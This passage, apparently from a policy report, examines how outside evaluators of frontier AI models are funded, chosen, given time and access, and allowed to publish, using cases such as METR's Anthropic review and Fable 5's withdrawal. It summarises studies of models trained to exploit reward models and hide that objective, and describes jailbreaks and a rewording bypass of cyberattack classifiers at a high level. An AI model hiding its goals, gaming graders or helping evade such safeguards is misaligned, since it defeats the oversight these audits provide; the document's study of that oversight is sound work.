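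If the developer had to publish all the results from the same three evaluators, a model that passed all three would have only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. An outsider therefore needs to know how many evaluators the developer asked, as well as what the published report found.

Shopping around for an evaluator helps the developer only if evaluators make different mistakes. If all three used the same tests and had the same blind spots, they would all pass or all fail the same model, and the figure would stay at 2.4%. But shared blind spots would also remove the benefit of publishing all three reports.

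Developers could announce each outside evaluation when it begins, so that they couldn't quietly drop any with disappointing results. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results for the same reason. An announcement would sometimes reveal that a new model was coming. To avoid this, the developer could file the notice with a regulator and publish it at launch.

Evaluators might resist this too if they need companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of its pilot risk assessment in early 2026. The pilot offered companies a "silent exit option", which was defensible because the exercise was voluntary and they might otherwise not have joined. But if a company can leave after it has some idea of the findings, outsiders will see results only for the companies that were content to stay. This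 is the same selection problem as shopping for an evaluator, except that the selection is among companies instead of evaluators.

### Who funds AI evaluators

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on taking developers' money.

METR relies mainly on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on loss of control. METR reports in its *Updates* that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Even if that has to last several years, it is a large sum for this field, almost five times the budget Sexton gives for CAISI.

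Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid for their work. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, and it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. Apollo regards this arrangement as temporary, until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

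Apollo's rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular answer, but not from hiring someone else next time, which is how Gujarat's plants put pressure on their auditors. METR has no fee to lose, but it needs access to unreleased models, which only developers can give. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free use is valuable because thorough tests need a lot of computing power. A developer could punish METR by withholding its next model, without affecting METR's budget.

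METR nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases are evidence of independence, but they don't show how often evaluators have softened a finding, because readers can't tell a softened finding from any other. The Gujarat researchers could detect the false reports only because somebody else had measured the same chimneys.

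Donors can also bias an evaluator. Many people give to AI safety organisations because they fear a catastrophe, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing alarming might find it harder to raise money. Some organisations also depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone to Epoch AI, a research group whose work includes AI benchmarks. Nothing suggests that the money has influenced its results. But if a donor-funded evaluator became so anxious that it failed 30% of safe models instead of 10%, the chance that a failed model was really dangerous would drop from 47% to 23%, and developers would have a good excuse for ignoring the evaluator.

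If the main goal is to stop dangerous releases, an evaluator biased towards alarm would do less damage than one biased towards leniency. Its bias would still make a mandatory check much harder to defend.

### Personal ties and other business

Evaluators can have personal and workplace ties to developers as well as financial ones. METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some staff from AI companies. METR disclosed in one report that some of the people directly involved had "close personal relationships with AI company staff", NPR reported. It has since adopted a policy of weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs, and it promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

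The investigation of the Hugging Face breach brought these ties to wider attention. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi quotes METR's reply that he joined after the investigation ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not judging a spouse's organisation at the time, but it is unclear whether the couple already knew that the appointment was likely. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

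An evaluator's ties to developers could bias a finding in either direction. Someone who used to work at Anthropic might be gentle with former colleagues or hard on OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a more predictable reason to be gentle, and frontier developers can pay far more than a nonprofit.

People who defend evaluators' ties to developers usually argue that nobody else could do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. This is true of most technical fields, and excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would leave evaluators who understood the models less well. That is a reason to choose carefully within the field, for example by keeping a developer's recent employees and the spouses of its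 staff off evaluations of its models. Anka Reuel points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too.

Accenture, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, has a different kind of conflict because it also helps sell Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, and described Accenture as a partner in getting large companies to adopt it. NPR found that the two firms did not mention the possible conflict in their press releases announcing the evaluation work nine months later.

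Accenture both promotes Claude and evaluates it, much like a garage that earns more from repairs than from tests. A report that delayed a major model could hurt another part of the company, and might hurt executives above the evaluators, even if the evaluators have no personal stake in Claude's sales and the firm keeps its departments apart. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule would make Accenture choose between promoting Claude and evaluating it.

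Disclosure helps, and METR's is unusually frank. The AEF-1 standard, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, includes questions about conflicts of interest. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company still doesn't know how much to discount the findings. The regulator in Gujarat knew that plants paid their auditors but couldn't tell from this which readings were false.

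### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

The most direct way to apply the lesson of the Gujarat experiment would be to stop developers from choosing their evaluators or paying them directly. All developers above a certain size would pay into a fund, and a third party would assign an evaluator for each release or each year and pay it from the fund.

The fund would be affordable. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million. That would pay for about 30 moderately deep audits at $1 million each, the starting price given by Brundage and colleagues. If one company left in anger, the fund would shrink by a sixth, whereas an evaluator that relied on fees from two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Contributions would have to be compulsory to remove the pressure entirely, since the companies could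 otherwise threaten to leave together.

Pooled funding alone would still let developers decide who evaluates their models. METR already has money that no developer controls, but it works on a model only when the developer lets it in. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from losing funding over unflattering findings, but they let the company decide which evaluators to embed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would still choose their own verifiers. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly, so having a third party assign auditors would depart from ordinary practice.

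Someone has to assign evaluators to developers. The developers' industry body would have nearly the same interests as the developers. A government agency would be more independent of them, but a hostile administration could send the harshest evaluators to a company it disliked. Drawing evaluators at random from a published list avoids both problems, if neither the developers nor the government controls who gets on the list.

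Developers would reasonably want to object to some evaluators, such as one with weak security or one that also worked for a rival. Those objections need limits, because a company that can strike three names from a list of four can choose its evaluator. It would be safer to allow objections only for stated reasons and let the assigning body rule on them.

Frequent reassignment would also be wasteful. An auditor can learn to sample a chimney's smoke in a day, but METR's six embedded staff have to learn how a whole company builds and monitors its models. For complex audits with high starting costs, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A term of two or three years that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would let evaluators use what they had learned without having to please anyone to keep the job. The fixed end date matters because evaluators might still grow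 fond of the people they work beside.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms worked there in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the reformed scheme than it could use. But a draw to choose an evaluator for biological risks in AI might have only one or two eligible candidates.

### Why risk judgements are harder to re-check

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same spot by the same method. If the auditor reported 140 and the college doing the re-check found 300, one reading was probably wrong, and the regulator could make a good guess about which one. Anyone with the equipment and permission to enter could have repeated the measurement.

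A second team can check some of an AI evaluator's work by rerunning a benchmark, retrying a reported jailbreak or counting how many logs in a sample show a rule violation. The developer would need to keep an exact copy of the model and its filters for these checks, since it could otherwise update the model overnight. Randomly rechecking such results and paying evaluators more for accuracy seem practical.

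The most important conclusion for a release is usually a judgement, such as that a model's safeguards are good enough or that its strange behaviour in tests is probably harmless. Two competent people can disagree about the same evidence, and no outside measurement can show who is right. Even if the model never causes a catastrophe, that doesn't prove the evaluator's judgement was correct, because the evaluator may have been lucky.

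Evaluators also make far fewer judgements than auditors take readings. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an evaluator who gives three overall verdicts a year would have only a 49% chance of having any re-checked, and a disagreement might prove nothing about the evaluator's honesty.

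Bonuses for accuracy could even make evaluations worse if they covered only results that others can reproduce. Evaluators would spend more time getting benchmark scores right and less on work that matters more, such as reading decision records or thinking about what the tests had missed.

A second evaluator can still examine the reasoning behind a judgement. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's use of a survey without having to know how dangerous the model was. An assigning body could give a random sample of evaluators' full reports to another team and ask whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Such reviews would catch careless arguments and obvious favouritism. They would be much less likely to catch an evaluator who had avoided looking where they might find problems, unless the second team also had access to the company and could look there itself.

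## How much time, access and freedom to publish evaluators get

A common fund could free evaluators from depending on developers' money, but the developer would still decide when they get the model, how long they have it, how much of the company they can examine and what they may publish. Evaluators with too little time or access can miss a danger, and those who find one may not be allowed to tell the public.

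### Testing periods since 2024

Some system cards and evaluators' reports state how long the outside tests took. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures up to April 2026. A few entries may be wrong, because miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. The figures for Astra come from NPR, and the weekday counts are approximate conversions.

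| Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
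| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing on 5 | 4 |

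The EU's Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most large-scale risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August.

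The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, since neither document sets a strict minimum and a modest update needs less testing than a new kind of model. UK AISI had tested Opus 4.5 about ten weeks before Opus 4.6, so it could presumably reuse much of that work. This defence is weaker for Astra, which OpenAI described as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although SecureBio was testing it for biological risks.

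The table also doesn't establish a trend. Many models had outside tests of unknown length, and some earlier periods were apparently longer. OpenAI's outside testers began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, though OpenAI didn't say how long any one tester had. Google gave testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects the problem to get worse.

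Developers have an understandable reason to resist giving evaluators 20 business days. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so waiting that long after finishing each model would take up 38% of that interval. Starting the outside tests while the developer is still working on the model would reduce the delay, but then evaluators may not be testing the version that the public gets.

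### What evaluators lose when time is cut

An evaluator first has to connect its tools to the model and check that they work. It can then run its standard tests, many of which are automatic and might take a day or two. The slower work comes next, when the evaluator looks for better prompts and tools, reads the model's attempts, and designs new experiments to explain anything odd. If the developer fixes a problem, somebody should test the fix. Finally, the evaluator has to write up the results and give the developer a chance to correct mistakes.

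When time is short, evaluators usually still run the automatic tests, so the system card can still contain a full table of scores. Readers can't tell from the scores that evaluators had no time to check whether the model lacked an ability or the test had failed to bring it out. SecureBio had little time with Astra, so it narrowed its assessment, and then it lost another day. Apollo responded more drastically to the same problem by refusing to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

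A rough calculation shows how much cutting the testing time might matter. Suppose a 20-day test catches 80% of unsafe releases, like the stricter check in the opening example. Set-up takes two days, and evaluators who haven't yet found a flaw have the same chance of finding it on each of the other 18. If the developer allows only four days, two are left for searching, and the test catches 1 − 0.2^(1/9), or about 16%, of unsafe releases. With the same rate of false alarms, a pass would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 9.4%, instead of 2.4%, which would make the stricter check perform much like the weaker one.

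Real searches are less regular than this. Evaluators often find obvious flaws on the first day, so a short test could do better when the developer has been careless, but would do worse when finding a flaw takes a new experiment.

Evaluators working under tight limits can protect the quality of their results by choosing what to leave out. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, in a post that AISI summarised, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision their results are supposed to inform. An evaluator with four days would probably do better to test one claim properly than five badly. It would then have to report that it hadn't tested the other four, or readers might assume it had found no problems with them.

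### Whether the public gets the version they tested

Evaluators who test a model before its release often work on a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. miclchen warns that such versions could differ meaningfully from the released models.

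Changes made to a model after evaluators test it may be good or bad. The developer might add safeguards because of what the evaluators found, which is partly why it asked them to test the model. But further training can also make the model more capable or change its behavior in ways nobody intended. An outsider who knows only that somebody tested "an early version" can't tell how much of the result still applies.

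Evaluators can start early and still get accurate results if they test twice. They could spend several weeks developing attacks and learning how the model works on an early checkpoint, then a day or two repeating the most revealing tests on the final version. If the results changed a lot, they would have reason to take longer. The second test is quick because the slow work is already done, but the developer has to stop changing the model for those last few days. The developer should also state in the system card which results came from which version.

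### What each level of access makes possible

More time helps evaluators only if they have access to what they need to examine. Access can be classed as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but what an evaluator can learn can differ greatly within each class.

| What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible | What remains hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Attacking the safeguards as a criminal would | Whether the model can't help or merely refuses |
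| Queries with filters off and fewer trained refusals | Measuring dangerous abilities more directly | Whether the model is holding back |
| The model's unedited written reasoning | Reading its plans and any remarks about being in a test | Thoughts that it doesn't write down |
| Model internals | Studying or altering the activity behind an answer, and training the model further | What that activity means, since the methods are immature |
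| Training data | Finding out what the developer rewarded, and whether the model had seen the test questions | How the model generalised from the data |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Checking incidents, disputes and the reasons for a decision | Anything that staff hide or never wrote down |

Evaluators need different kinds of access to check different parts of the case for a release. They need the model without its filters to measure its abilities, and with them to judge its safeguards. They will find flaws in the safeguards faster if they know how the safeguards work. They can find out whether the developer could have waited another month only by seeing its records and talking to its staff.

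Evaluators also don't always gain access in the order shown in the table. METR's embedded staff, for example, can question Anthropic's employees freely but can't see the architecture of its models.

An evaluator may also get only a document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a document can find gaps in its argument, but they have to assume that the company got its facts right and left out nothing important.

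### The search for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested in 2025 whether auditors could discover something that a model was hiding. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. For example, the model learned that these graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal that it was doing this.

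Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, attacks that got the model to reveal what it knew, and tools for interpreting its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model queries and did not find the objective.

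The only one of the four teams to fail was the one with the least access. This fits the case for deep access, but four teams are very few. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have had a one-in-four chance of falling on that team. The three successful teams all had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each helped. Some of the training data also consisted of invented documents describing the graders' errors, so a team searching the data could find something close to a written explanation. Auditors of an ordinary model might not find one.

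Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) returned to the question on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 14 kinds of hidden behaviour into a set of 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own gave the agent little help, apparently because it didn't use them effectively.

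The agent's results don't contradict the 2025 experiment, since human experts may be better at using the same tools. But they suggest that access to a model's internals isn't enough if the auditor can't interpret them. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, so the 2025 model may have been one of the easier cases. On this evidence, an evaluator with little time might do better to ask for training data and a version with the filters off than for the model's internals.

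### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out a much longer investigation at Anthropic, spending the 11 weeks from 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It wasn't judging whether any particular model was safe enough to release. But the pace of research matters for releases, because Anthropic's policy requires extra precautions for models that can automate AI research, and because faster progress leaves less time to understand each model.

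The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did METR's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had roughly 57 weekdays, while SecureBio had four for Astra. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the access Anthropic gave as unprecedented. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, surveys of its staff, and internal forecasts. METR also held about 15 interviews, and its researchers met often with two of the company's leading experts on measuring the acceleration. But the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

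METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR's estimates varied with the models and methods it used.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
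|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its version of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed-up of 1.9 means that scores rose almost as much in one year as they previously rose in two. According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first would matter a good deal, because understating the earlier rate of progress inflates the speed-up. If Anthropic's earlier progress had been 36% faster than its scores indicated, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to 1.4.

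Access to the unreleased models affected the conclusion about the pace of progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the results with internal models included don't fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for that pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the internal models finished training between July and October, so an outsider would have had no scores for them.

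METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but they are hard to interpret. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish.

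METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes are good evidence that depth of access matters, since METR might in good faith have published a different conclusion if it had stopped after six weeks.

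The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic described the speed-up in its public August report as "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but readers couldn't see how close that guess was to two.

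METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, the date its assessment covered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

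METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secrets.

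Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions more fully in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the matter, and promised that it would publish its own analysis.

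This is a serious argument, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interests. If the redacted pages explained how to double the pace of AI research, publishing them might be reckless. However, a developer could use the same argument to hide almost anything that explained its progress. The company that judges what is too dangerous to publish also benefits from keeping it secret.

It is hard to guess whether the redactions might make the estimate look too low or too high, because Anthropic had no simple reason to want either. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. News that its research was moving twice as fast could please investors but alarm regulators.

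METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but METR based its judgement partly on redacted evidence. Readers can't tell how strongly that evidence supports a doubling, or whether METR missed a better explanation for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The estimate reflects the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project.

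In May 2026, METR could criticise Anthropic's survey of its staff because it knew the number of participants and the questions. But nobody outside the two organisations can examine METR's hidden evidence in the same way, so an honest mistake in METR's reasoning could go uncorrected for years.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that experts need to see the evidence and debate it.

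Her argument weakens the comparison with financial auditing. A financial auditor's short opinion is enough because accountants broadly agree on what a company's books should contain and how to check them. There are no agreed rules for estimating how much AI speeds up research, so two honest evaluators with the same private files could reach quite different answers. A verdict without an explanation is more acceptable for narrower questions, such as whether the tested model is the released one, because another evaluator would almost certainly give the same answer.

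There are ways to share evidence without giving it to rivals. A second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own opinion. thezvi would rather Congress subpoenaed the report. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted parts after a fixed time. If progress is really twice as fast as before, details of how it built its models in 2026 should lose their value to competitors unusually quickly.

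### Who has the last word on publication

METR had not always faced such heavy redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, it found that the company's public reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers could therefore give more weight to the evidence in those reports.

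The rules for a review can matter as much as how the company uses them. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, or to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. This is reassuring about that review but much less so about the arrangement, because a vetoed review would never appear, and the public couldn't tell from the published reviews whether a company had vetoed others.

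A company's veto over publication can also influence an evaluator even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who has spent weeks on a report and knows the company can block it has a reason to phrase the worst finding gently. Disclosing redactions doesn't reveal this, because the evaluator chose the softer wording.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the problem keeps returning because the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and important evidence about a model's risks. If a new training method makes a model more deceptive, for instance, an evaluator may be unable to explain the danger without describing the method. Another source said that Anthropic had recently become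 more open in its negotiations.

Anthropic announced better terms for METR's embedded team on 15 October. Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR may publicly challenge any redactions without revealing what they conceal. McCandlish says the November report came from a separate project that began well before this arrangement. Its heavy redactions therefore don't prove that Anthropic broke the new terms, but they show how much a company might want to remove when an evaluator studies its most valuable secrets.

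The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that every developer allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. No common rule currently exists. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while others' work reaches the public only through the developer's system card. Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

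Evaluators shouldn't publish everything. According to AISI, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or details of working jailbreaks. This material could directly help criminals, and future models trained on it could learn the answers to the tests. Withholding trade secrets, by contrast, often mainly benefits the developer. A fair publication rule could let the evaluator decide what would help criminals and have an independent third party settle disputes over what would help competitors.

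## Whether outside findings change release decisions

A developer can give an evaluator plenty of time, deep access and the right to publish, and then ignore the findings. In June 2026, however, Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 came off the market because of an outside finding, about a day after the US government received it. Experts still disagree about whether the finding justified the response.

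### What testers knew before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners but offered Fable 5 to everyone, adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous help with cyberattacks. In most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. The classifiers matter because the underlying model is unusually good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), with safeguards off, the model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a test involving the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

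Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the time spent attacking the safeguards before launch at thousands of hours. That total covers work by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, so outsiders did only part of it. The system card describes these outside efforts, among others:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
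|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks, later extended to several steps of some longer attacks; no reliable way to complete one |
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
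| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One successful attack on Firefox and a few on simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |

The public bounty is probably rather weak evidence, although it looks the most impressive. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so many of them must have been quick. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked, as a real attacker might.

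UK AISI tested the final version of the safeguards and got further than most testers. It cautioned that its results were interim and came from a compressed testing period, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI found its first jailbreak within hours, so the safeguards met that standard only if a jailbreak for single questions doesn't count.

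Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that limited jailbreaks existed, and said so publicly. It judged that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and that they had raised no objection.

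### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found that rewording a request could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws it would otherwise have refused to look for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about the bypass; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
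| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive; users lose access by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

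The US export-control directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Axios reconstructed the first days, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported the partial release.

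The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the directive contained no details of the security concern. The accounts are compatible, since Amodei apparently argued that the bypass was too minor to justify withdrawing the model, and officials took this as a lack of seriousness.

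Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Evidence of a real attack would greatly strengthen the government's case, but it is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic says they never raised the matter with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, which he said this kind of letter didn't require (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders would need to see CAISI's assessment to know how much it added to Amazon's report, but in early June officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for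 AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it loses money when Anthropic has to withdraw one. It also builds competing models, so it could gain from a withdrawal. Neither interest affects whether the bypass worked, which Anthropic could test for itself.

Amazon's motives matter more in judging how it reported the finding. A company that wanted a quick fix would normally tell the developer first, while a competitor might prefer to tell the White House. It isn't clear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it tested Fable 5. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was acting more like an evaluator chosen by the government than a rival looking for flaws.

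### What the bypass showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she is apparently the only outside expert to have read the report. She thinks the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because people who defend software need the same help. Anthropic chose her, so her opinion isn't fully independent, but unlike most people in the debate, she had seen the evidence.

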